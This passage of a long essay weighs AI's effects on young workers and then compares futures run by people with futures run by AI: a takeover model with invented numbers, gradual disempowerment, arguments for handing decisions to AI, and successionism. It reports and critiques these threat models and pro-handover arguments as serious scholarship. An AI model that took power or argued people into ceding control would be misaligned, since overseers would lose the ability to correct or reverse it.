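| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 |
| What the figures measure | People employed | New permanent contracts |
| More exposed occupations | Down about 11% | Down 28.3% |
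| Less exposed occupations | Up about 10% | Down 7.5% |

In the American data, young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and overall employment has held up. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work.

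The French study covers more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young workers has fallen in the occupations exposed to AI, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at about 75,000 hires a year. Translators and journalists are among the most exposed. The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations shrinks with age. But young people are also leaving permanent jobs less often, with departures down 23% in exposed occupations and 6% elsewhere. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

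Neither study proves that AI caused the change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and list problems with their own evidence. Some differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks after controlling for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample. They also argue that the gap should be taken seriously because it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked and persists when technology firms are excluded.

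Other data are mixed. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, used government records and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed industries and states. A working paper by Lodefalk and colleagues, as described by ProMarket, found little effect on the total number of jobs but slower hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where many young women work. Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu found no evidence of a significant and widespread fall in the hiring of recent graduates, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA devait frapper durement les jeunes diplômés* (2026). These findings can all be true, because a graduate who can't get a job in customer service may find one in a hospital. Exposed occupations can therefore shrink without much change in graduates' overall employment.

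The pattern so far is quite different from what happened to the weavers, who mostly kept their work but at much lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in base pay, while young people are losing the chance to start. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody gets fired. It could also last, since a person who never gets a first job as a translator can't become an experienced one. But young people have more time to change occupations than a fifty-year-old weaver did, and three and a half years is too short to tell which matters more.

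### What standard the past can set

Doing at least as well as the industrial revolution is too low a standard of broad benefit for the people who have to live through a transition. Office workers in the Boom lose 20% of their income, while hand weavers in the industrial revolution lost 59% of theirs, so the Boom easily meets the standard. It would still do so if the office workers stayed poor for thirty years while their grandchildren became rich.

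The opposite standard would require a Pareto improvement, with nobody worse off than before. The power loom fails it, and so does almost every other change that raised living standards. The abolition of slavery fails too, because the standard protects whatever people already have, however they got it, and slave owners lost what the law had treated as their property. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

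A change passes the compensation test if the winners could pay the losers, even if they never do, so the power loom would have passed. Britain could have afforded the payment. It had perhaps 240,000 hand weavers around 1820, and making up the 141 pence a week that each had lost would have cost about £7 million a year, or roughly 2.5% of national income. Paying anyone who took up weaving would have attracted still more newcomers, so a sensible scheme would have covered existing weavers and helped their children into other trades. The £20 million that Britain paid slave owners would have funded nearly three years of these payments.

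We can make better use of the past by comparing the losses of the worst-hit group with what it would have cost to prevent them, and holding the next transition to the standard that earlier governments could have met but didn't. Under this standard, people could still lose a particular job or a privileged position, but it would be unacceptable to leave them poor for decades when a small part of the gains would have prevented it. The standard is vague about how much help is enough, but we can use it to fault what happened to the weavers without objecting to the loom itself.

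Past transitions don't guarantee that wages will eventually recover. British workers gained after 1840 because employers needed them, and they could strike because their absence was costly. In the 2026 model by Growiec and colleagues, that need disappears once AI can do every essential task. If so, a period of stagnant wages like the one Britain had before 1840, known as Engels' pause, would end only through deliberate policy, not through demand for workers as it did in Britain.

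### The same discoveries without AI

Another benchmark is the progress people would make without transformative AI. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His prediction assumes that people would have made these discoveries anyway, and that AI would let them happen sooner.

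Suppose AI brings a century of medical discoveries in ten years, arriving evenly over the decade instead of over a hundred years. Without AI, a woman with 30 years left to live would have seen the first 30 years' worth. With AI she sees all of them, so she gains 70 years' worth that would have come too late for her. A baby who would have lived 73 years gains only 27 years' worth. Someone born 110 years from now gains nothing from this speed-up, because the discoveries would have been made by then anyway, although AI might have found others. On this benchmark, the benefit goes mainly to people alive now, and the oldest gain most if they live through the decade.

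The comparison also limits how much of the benefit can be credited to AI. If AI finds a cure 40 years early, the benefit from AI is the lives of patients who would have died in those 40 years, not of everyone the cure ever saves. Progress would continue without AI. World life expectancy has risen by about 15 years over the past half-century, nearly all of it before AI made any difference to medicine.

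Kapoor and colleagues doubt that faster discovery would be enough, because clinical trials take years. In a hypothetical example, a new drug needs four years of research and eight years of trials. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Halving the length of the trials would cut it to eight years without AI, and doing both would cut it to 4.4. Kapoor and colleagues also want to redesign the trials, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

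A fair estimate of what AI adds should therefore use as its baseline a world where people have already made the reforms that don't depend on AI. AI and faster trials together save 7.6 of the 12 years, but AI saves only 3.6 years if people have already halved the length of trials.

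## Futures run by people compared with futures run by AI

A baseline in which people have already made sensible reforms assumes that whoever is in charge would want to make them. With advanced AI, a single person might end up in charge. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson compares an AI taking over the world with a person using AI to do the same. He leans towards thinking that the person would be worse.

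### Why a human dictator might be worse

Davidson starts by comparing where people and AI systems get their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people can still benefit from both. Developers try to reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. In his view, current models are already kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

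A person who seizes power is also likely to be worse than average. Davidson expects someone self-obsessed and callous. People sometimes hurt others for revenge or pleasure, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. An AI able to take over would also have to be extremely capable, so it would be less likely than a person to ruin the future by mistake, though a dictator who followed AI advice could avoid the same mistakes.

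Some of his own points weaken the case. A dictator with unlimited wealth and no rivals has less to gain from mistreating anyone. Future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward finishing the job and not being kind. An AI trained this way might use much of the future for things of no value to anyone.

Readers raised further objections in an online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. AI systems have often learned goals that their designers didn't intend. One meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead, and the mistakes of more capable systems may be harder to recognise. Extinction also seems more likely after an AI takeover than after a human one. Most of what people want beyond physical comfort, including love, admiration and fear, comes from other people, so even a human tyrant would probably keep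 some of them alive. Another reader replied that a tyrant might find AI companions just as satisfying and kill nearly everyone else. That is possible, but any survivors would have some chance of regaining their freedom.

### A takeover as evidence of bad values

Even if the average AI is better than the average person, the comparison should be between an AI that has seized power and a person who has. Developers will try to build AI that accepts human control. If it takes over anyway, their methods have failed to do that and may also have failed to give it good values. Davidson accepts that this counts against AI, because we know much less about the range of values that AI systems might have than about the range among people.

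An example with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the ranking. Each agent gets a score for how good its values are from a human point of view. Human scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI scores have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 3. Suppose that agents seize power if they get the chance and their score is below −1, which is true of 16% of people and 31% of AIs. For a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, the average score below a cutoff c is

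μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The average is about −1.5 for the people who would seize power and about −2.9 for the AIs that would take over. So although the average AI is better than the average person, the AIs that would take over are, on average, much worse than the people who would seize power.

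With this cutoff, the reversal happens once the AI spread is above about 1.13, so AI values don't have to be three times as varied as human ones. The reversal also assumes that agents seize power because they have bad values, and that the cutoff is the same for people and AIs. The table shows what happens when we change these assumptions.

| Who seizes power | Average person | Average AI | Which is better |
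|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, whatever their values | 0 | 0.5 | AI |
| Anyone with values below −1 | −1.5 | −2.9 | Person |
| People below −3 and AIs below −1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | AI |
| Anyone who scores below −1 for respecting limits | −0.3 | −0.2 | AI |

The third row reflects Davidson's suspicion that only an unusually bad person would end up ruling the world. The last row reflects his main doubt about the cutoff. He thinks whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on its long-term aims. Someone who wants to end poverty might stage a coup, while a selfish person who respects the law would not. In that row, each agent therefore has a separate score for respecting limits, with the same mean and spread as its values and a correlation of 0.2 with them. People and AIs come out equal at a correlation of about 0.26, and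 people come out better at higher correlations.

The reply is therefore strong only if developers who fail to make an AI accept limits usually also fail to give it good aims. Nobody knows how strongly the two failures are correlated. The example also puts cruelty and indifference on one scale, although a universe full of suffering is much worse than an empty one. It also leaves out how likely each kind of takeover is.

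Few people who want humans to stay in control have a dictator in mind. The earlier example of three groups assumed that whoever controlled the human-run future would share the gains. If a dictator kept everything, a person would still be in control, but office workers and farmers could be worse off than under the Boom.

### Whether total utilitarians should prefer people

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett questions the preference for human control more generally. If an asteroid destroyed all complex life on Earth, our civilisation would produce no more well-being. But if AI replaced people, its civilisation might still spread through space and contain vast numbers of minds with good lives. A total utilitarian, who doesn't mind whose well-being it is, therefore needs a further reason to think that replacement by AI would be nearly as bad as the asteroid.

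One possible reason to prefer a future run by people is that AI might not be conscious. Barnett thinks sufficiently sophisticated AI probably would be, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in people and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm. Another is that people might do more to fill the universe with happy lives. Barnett doubts this too, because few people are utilitarians and most spend their money on themselves and their families. Many would rather preserve wild land than build data centres on it, even if they could run huge numbers of happy minds there. AI systems learn from human writing, so they may absorb our moral ideas without sharing every intuition that conflicts with utilitarianism.

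Barnett concludes that total utilitarianism gives no clear reason to prefer human control. He disputes the claim that concern for total well-being, without any special attachment to the human species, is enough to justify a long delay. He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, and he supports work on making AI share human preferences.

His critics reply that most of the value in the future would come from agents who deliberately pursue it. Suppose ordinary economic activity creates one unit of well-being per unit of resources as a side effect, while deliberately creating good lives produces 1,000. If people devote 99% of their resources to ordinary activity and 1% to creating good lives, 100 units of resources produce 1,099 units of well-being. An AI civilisation that devoted everything to ordinary activity would produce only 100, even if every AI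 in it were conscious. The important question is then whether any of those who control the resources want to create good lives, as we know some people do.

One critic makes this point with a toy model of a million possible value systems. If humanity holds 1,000 of them in equal shares, including total utilitarianism, then total utilitarianism guides a thousandth of humanity's resources. If an AI's values are instead selected at random from the million, total utilitarianism's expected share is a millionth.

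Barnett answers that the same reasoning should make us fear our own descendants. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so there may be few utilitarians 500 years from now. He also thinks that creating good experiences is a simple enough aim for many kinds of mind to adopt. In his view, an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons also adds to total well-being.

The comparison with descendants is fair, but our descendants will probably have more in common with us than AI will. They will feel pleasure and pain and sympathise with one another, and these capacities are probably part of why some people became utilitarians. Total utilitarians therefore have some reason to prefer a future run by people, but we can only guess how strong it is. One critic tentatively estimates that a future under AI that had seized power would have 10% to 30% of the value of one under human control.

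Human control also keeps a choice open, because people could decide later to give power to AI, while an AI that had seized power might never give it back. Barnett thinks this helps only if people would choose well. But even someone who trusts neither people nor AI has some reason to put off a decision that nobody can reverse.

### Other people's values

Much of the fear of AI takeover comes from the idea that value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future shaped by almost the right values could still be worthless. A superintelligence that cared about happiness but had no concept of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Someone with the power to rearrange galaxies could act completely differently under two sets of values that agree in every familiar case.

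In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to AI. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in something like Nozick's experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would ruin the future too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it.

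Taken to its limit, the argument would leave you unable to trust anyone else. You couldn't even trust yourself next year, since you might read a book that changed your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI with arbitrary goals. People might also come to agree if they thought for long enough, but he warns that nobody has adequately defended this convenient hope.

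He suggests that the problem is partly about the balance of power. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and elections rarely let anyone gain absolute power. Dividing power among many AIs wouldn't be enough by itself, since all of them might be indifferent to us. People with good values need enough power to protect themselves, but not all of it.

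A reader of the essay pointed out that adding minds with different values isn't always a threat. Population growth reduces each person's share of power, but the reader doubted that we would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. The fragility of value is therefore a better argument for sharing power widely than for reserving it for humans.

### Leading in name only

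People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers as pay. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces people in these roles, they lose that leverage, and elections have to protect them without it.

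Competition could push organisations to give up human control even if everyone would prefer to keep it. Suppose an economy has two equal halves. In one, a person must approve every major decision, and output grows by 10% a year. In the other, AI makes the decisions and output grows by 20%. After 20 years, the first half produces almost seven times as much, but its share of the economy has fallen from 50% to 15%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities.

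AI could also come to run a government. Ministers might still sign every law while AI systems drafted it, explained it and carried it out. A minister who wanted to check their work might have to ask another AI. Rival countries would have reason to do the same, because a state that waited for human decisions could fall behind in trade or war.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He expects people living on a basic income to spend much of their time campaigning for larger payments, which would give governments a reason to weaken their influence. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that redistribution can shift the problem from the economy to the state. A government that pays its citizens with money from AI companies has power over them and doesn't depend on their taxes. This strengthens Growiec and colleagues'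 case for giving people their own capital, though a government that no longer needed its citizens could take that too.

Duvenaud thinks the best reason for hope is that people would have AI advisers to warn them and help them coordinate. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. Governments might also refuse to let citizens use AI that could organise effective opposition.

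*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption, and notes that in one of them nobody challenges the AI systems that take over decisions. This criticism weakens gradual disempowerment more as a forecast than as a warning, since people can still intervene while their votes matter. Disempowerment could begin well before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it.

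People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so delegation alone doesn't mean they have lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to get it back. This suggests that a practical test of whether a transition is human-led is whether people could still change its direction if they wanted to. A country could fail this test even if people held every office. The spread of farming, which nobody planned, might also have failed it.

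### Better results and the right to decide

We might want people to lead because they would get better results than AI, or because they have a right to decide their own future even if an AI would decide better. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must "always retain control over AI systems". "Always" is easier to defend by appealing to that right than to results, because an AI might one day make better decisions than people do.

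The objections to human leadership affect the two reasons differently.

| Objection | Effect on the case from better results | Effect on the case from a right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A human dictator could be worse than an AI | Weakens the case for rule by any human, but not for shared rule | None, because a dictator takes the right away from everyone else |
| AI minds could have as much well-being as people | Weakens it for total utilitarians, but not for people who care mainly about those now alive | None, unless total well-being is all that matters |
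| Small differences in values could ruin the future | Weakens it, because people's values differ too | Little, though it favours dividing power |
| Competition may set the direction | Weakens it if people lead only in name | Shows that holding office is not enough to exercise the right |
| Digital minds could greatly outnumber people | Weakens it if people would neglect them | Limits it, because digital minds may have the same right |

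*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) brings together several philosophical arguments about the right to decide. David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that knowing more gives someone the authority to rule. John Rawls holds that political power must be justifiable to citizens by reasons they can understand, which may be impossible if they cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning. Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. On his view, a perfectly kind superintelligence that nobody could overrule would still dominate us.

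Joseph Raz's account of authority is more open to rule by AI. He holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. We can follow a doctor's advice without understanding all the medicine behind it, provided we can tell whether patients get better. But people may be unable to judge a superintelligence's results for themselves.

Rost applies six tests, including accountability and the ability to correct mistakes, to a superintelligence with limited authority, and finds serious failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting what the AI may decide and making the system more resilient. The problems that Rawls and Pettit identify would remain, and Rost thinks they require new political theory. Rost also warns that safeguards that normally back one another up could fail together, because they all depend on people's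 ability to oversee the AI.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, once it is well tested and reasons carefully about morality. The essay compares a human veto over such an AI to a novice's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. It responds to the charge that handing over these decisions would disenfranchise people by pointing out that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that few people object to denying children the vote.

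The chess comparison supports only the claim about results, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, whereas people disagree about what kind of future they want. The comparison with representatives is closer, but voters can remove a representative. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this, and would want an early handover to include a legal way for people to take power back. Such a law would achieve little unless people could enforce it against a system far more capable than they are. Otherwise, a handover approved by a worldwide vote would respect the voters' choice but leave later generations unable to reverse it.

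Bentham's Bulldog's strongest argument is that digital minds may one day vastly outnumber people, so keeping all power in human hands would exclude almost everyone. If those minds matter morally, people's right to decide their own future doesn't entitle them to decide the future of digital minds too. The essay suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. But digital minds don't yet exist in such numbers, and how many there will be depends partly on decisions people haven't made yet. The interests of minds nobody has created are a weak reason for people to give up those decisions now.

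## Whether more intelligence is good if no one's life improves

Digital minds have a claim on the future only if their lives can go well or badly. Some people would give AI the future partly because they value intelligence, whoever or whatever has it. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the main shaper of the future. Its advocates tend to mix three claims: that replacement is inevitable, that intelligence is good in itself, and that AI minds would live better lives than people do. Someone can accept one of these and reject the other two. Only the second conflicts with welfarism, the view that nothing is good in itself except the well-being of individuals.

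### An inevitable successor

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. First, humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, and no government that could impose one. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

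The last step is the weakest, because the cleverest people seldom run countries, and what an AI gains will depend partly on the goals its developers train it to pursue and what people let it control. The step about government is also open to question, because countries can restrain a technology without agreeing on much else. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and there may be none for superintelligence.

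Even if the outcome were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a big AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule everyone, thinks nobody can now stop it, and still says it is "not my preferred outcome". Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly, so people still have a lot to decide. He also wants any change to be voluntary, which it can't be if people have no power to refuse it.

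### Pride in a new kind of mind

Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from his prediction. He calls plants, animals and people replicators because they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks people are now starting to design minds that they do understand, and that those minds will be able to design others. He ranks this change, from "the point of view of the universe", with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

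He can tell this story without mentioning whether anyone's life gets better. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who made the phrase "the point of view of the universe" famous, however, used it to say that the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other. He was asking people to be impartial between individuals, which is only possible if there are individuals who can benefit.

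Sutton also suggested that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Parents are usually proud of what their children do, but they also hope their children will be happy. The comparison with AI is also limited because that hope makes sense only if AI can be happy or unhappy.

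Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", an entity more capable and intelligent than all of humanity and, as a result, more morally valuable. He most wants to see the growth of "potentia", roughly the powers by which a living thing persists and acts. Shapiro (2026), a former believer, takes potentia to mean "the spark of life" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, and summarises Faggella as saying that people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella also wants the successor to be conscious, so he combines the claim that capability is good in itself with the claim that AI minds would have richer lives.

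Critics have pressed successionists to define what they want more of. Complexity is a popular answer. A standard mathematical definition of a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce it, so a random string is more complex than any novel of the same length. Entropy, another candidate, is highest when matter has dispersed into a uniform gas. "Intelligence" avoids such results mainly because nobody has a formula for it to maximize. That is a good reason not to replace everything people value with more of one loosely defined quantity, though it doesn't prove that intelligence is worthless, since happiness has no agreed formula either.

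The claim that AI minds would live better lives is different because it depends on someone being better off. Shapiro supports it with the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which divides living things by how much they can change. Trees inherit their bodies and behaviour, people can also learn, and a machine could redesign its hardware as well as its ideas. Shapiro concludes that physics doesn't guarantee that people will always be superior to machines. That is correct, but being more adaptable isn't the same as having a better life. A mind that could rewrite itself might make itself happier, or might remove its ability to feel because feeling slowed it down. Shulman and Bostrom's argument that digital minds could get more well-being from each unit of resources is more relevant, and a welfarist can accept it.

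Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by AI but want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species. These posthumans would be extensions of existing people, who might upload their minds to computers. Who benefits from an upload depends on whether the original person survives it. Someone who wakes up inside the computer may have gained centuries of life, but if the computer runs only a copy, the original person has died and someone else lives those centuries.

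Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, is about people who would let an all-powerful AI control humanity's future. Anthropic's chief executive has denied supporting this, but Williams thinks his writing suggests otherwise. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favours such a handover. That is a rough figure from a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before publishing it. Supporting a handover doesn't require a new view of what is good. Someone could favour it purely because they expected people to live longer and happier lives under a wise AI.

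### Value to someone

Joseph Raz stated an opposing view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his humanistic principle, a thing is good or bad ultimately because of what it contributes, or could contribute, to the quality of human life. Because potential contributions count, a poem in a locked drawer can be good before anyone reads it. The contribution doesn't have to be practical either, since Raz thought that art could be part of a good life and not merely a means to one. His principle therefore allows intelligence and knowledge to be valuable in many ways, but not in a universe where they could never play a part in anyone's life.

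Taken literally, the principle is too narrow, because it would make a caged hen's pain bad only for its effect on people. Christine Korsgaard avoids this with her version in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), which is that whatever is good must be good for some creature, human or not. A welfarist can extend the idea to AI. If a digital mind enjoyed solving problems, its enjoyment would count even if humans had died out.

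"It improves someone's life" is therefore a broader test than "it improves people's lives", and many statements about AI use the narrower one. In a November 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI proposed a "humanist superintelligence", very capable AI that always serves people. He prefers systems that work within set limits on particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or finding cheaper clean energy, to an unbounded system that acts on its own. In an earlier essay, he wrote that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person.

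A welfarist can support this plan as long as the systems feel nothing. If they turned out to suffer, humanist superintelligence would improve people's lives by making other lives worse. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three books on the moral standing of such beings, and notes that more scientists now take seriously the possibility that insects are sentient and that AI soon will be. As the title suggests, welfarism could become very demanding if it counts every sentient being equally. Suleyman's plan largely avoids this difficulty by trying not to create sentient AI.

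People can also put human interests first without believing that humans have a special place in the universe. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) compare the arrival of AI with the discovery that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe, and suggest treating human and artificial intelligence as different planets, neither of which has to be the centre. Astronomers who accepted that the Earth was one planet among many didn't stop caring what happened to it. Similarly, someone can accept everything Sutton says about stars, planets and designed minds and still want the future to go well for people.

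The best argument for welfarism is that it explains why anyone should care about a supposed improvement. If half the people in a country were blind and the government blinded the rest, people would be more equal, but nobody would see better. Parfit used this kind of example against the view that equality is good in itself. The same objection applies to intelligence, because if no one gains from having more of it, it is hard to find anyone with a reason to be glad of the increase.

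Susan Wolf argues in her 2010 lecture *Good-for-Nothings* that reading *Middlemarch* is good for us because it is a great novel, and that welfarists often reverse this explanation. If the novel were great only because reading it is good for us, we would still need to know why reading it benefits us more than reading something we enjoy just as much. A welfarist can answer that the novel's insight and prose explain the benefit, and that these qualities would be worthless if no reader could ever appreciate them. This answer is compatible with welfarism, but a welfarist who gives it concedes that people value great novels for more than pleasure.

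Another objection comes from the philosopher Richard Routley, who in 1973 imagined the last person on Earth destroying every living thing within reach before dying. To set aside animal suffering, suppose that only forests are left. Many people still think it would be wrong to burn them, although nobody will miss them. Welfarists can reply that the act is wrong because of the person's spite, not the loss of the trees. That reply is less convincing if lightning starts the fire, since there is no spite to blame and some people still feel that something valuable has been lost. Others don't feel this, and neither reaction settles the matter.

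### Goods beyond welfare

G. E. Moore gave the classic argument that some things are good even if nobody benefits. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever can see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it was better that the beautiful world exist, and he used the example against Sidgwick, who saw no reason to produce beauty that no one could contemplate.

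Moore's general method was to imagine a thing existing completely alone, which sets aside its effects, and ask whether its existence would be good. A hospital seems good, but an empty hospital on a lifeless planet doesn't, which suggests that hospitals are good only because of what they do for patients.

W. D. Ross used similar comparisons in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He compared two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones, and thought the virtuous universe was clearly better. He argued in the same way that a universe whose inhabitants understood its laws was better than an equally happy and virtuous one whose inhabitants didn't. He listed four things as good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure to people who deserve it.

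Perfectionists develop the idea further, holding that a good life consists in exercising valuable capacities well, whether or not the person enjoys it. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) focuses on the capacities that are central to human nature, including reasoning about what to believe and what to do. Hurka gives more value to knowledge that is general and explains a lot. On his view, grasping a law of physics is therefore better than memorising a telephone directory, even though the directory contains more facts.

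These arguments are weaker against welfarism than they look. A welfarist who accepts an objective list of goods can say that virtue and knowledge improve the lives of people who have them, so the universes Ross prefers contain more well-being. Hurka would answer that a person's knowledge makes the world better even if it isn't good *for* that person. This disagreement has mattered little for most of history, because everything that knew a law of physics also had a life that could go well or badly. If AI can know things without feeling anything, knowledge could exist without any well-being.

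### A universe that thinks but feels nothing

Moore's method suggests testing the claim that intelligence is good in itself by comparing two universes. In the first, machines cover every planet. They prove theorems, build telescopes and explain the motion of every star. They feel nothing and never will, and they will never create or meet anyone who does. The second universe contains only empty space.

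The comparison works only if nothing in the first universe can benefit. Hedonism implies that nothing can, since there is no pleasure or pain. Desire theories may not, because a machine might want to prove a theorem and succeed. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents could have well-being in this way without being conscious. *In the infinite game there is no win condition* discusses a related proposal, to base moral value on agency instead of feeling, and whether it leads to absurd results. It might, since a chess program pursues a goal, but few people think that losing is bad for it. Still, anyone who accepts the proposal should count the machines as beneficiaries, and can prefer their universe while still holding that value is always value to someone.

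The table shows how the main views compare the two universes.

| View | Is the thinking universe better than the empty one? |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | No |
| Desire theory, if desires don't require feeling | Yes, if the machines mostly get what they want |
| Raz's humanistic principle | No, because nothing there could contribute to a human life |
| Moore in 1903 | Slightly, if it is more beautiful |
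| Moore in 1912, and Ross | No |
| Perfectionism about human nature | No, because it contains no humans |
| Perfectionism about any capable being | Possibly |
| Intelligence is good in itself | Yes |

The best-known defenders of goods beyond welfare give successionists little support. Even in *Principia Ethica*, Moore thought that unseen beauty had very little value compared with someone's enjoyment of beauty. By 1912, in *Ethics*, he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some feeling. Ross held that a universe without minds, by which he meant conscious minds, would contain nothing good in itself. A reader can therefore accept their arguments against welfarism and still see nothing good in a universe of unfeeling machines.

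People can use the test to find out which of the successionists' claims they believe. Someone who is excited by the thinking universe until they remember that nobody in it feels anything was probably imagining happy AI minds, and should care a great deal about whether AI is conscious. If they remain just as excited, they think intelligence is good in itself.

The test can't prove that either of them is right. It is hard to picture a universe without also picturing someone looking at it, and the thinking universe would be far more interesting to look at than empty space, so we may only be admiring how it would look. People also evolved among living things, and in their experience anything that solves problems can usually be helped or hurt. Their intuitions may therefore be unreliable about machines that no one has ever encountered.

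Comparing intelligence with nothing also can't show how much intelligence is worth, and a successionist needs it to be worth more than a tiny amount. Suppose that unfeeling machines around one star are worth a billionth of a human life. Machines around all 10²² stars within reach would then be worth ten trillion lives, about 1,200 times the number of people now alive. But people could settle the same stars, and even one happy person at each star would be worth a billion times as much as the machines. The machines would be worth more only if people would otherwise leave nearly all the stars unused.

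Moore himself identified a further limit of the test, since he thought the value of a whole could be very different from the sum of the values of its parts. Intelligence alone might be worth nothing, as might dim and ignorant pleasure, while a life that combines understanding with joy is worth a great deal. The test therefore leaves open how much intelligence adds to the lives of those who can feel. People who see nothing good in the thinking universe can still want AI to make discoveries, provided someone can appreciate them.

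### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics is a good place to look for this difference because AI can now produce knowledge there faster than people can absorb it. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that certain points where a particular function equals zero all lie on one line. It implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

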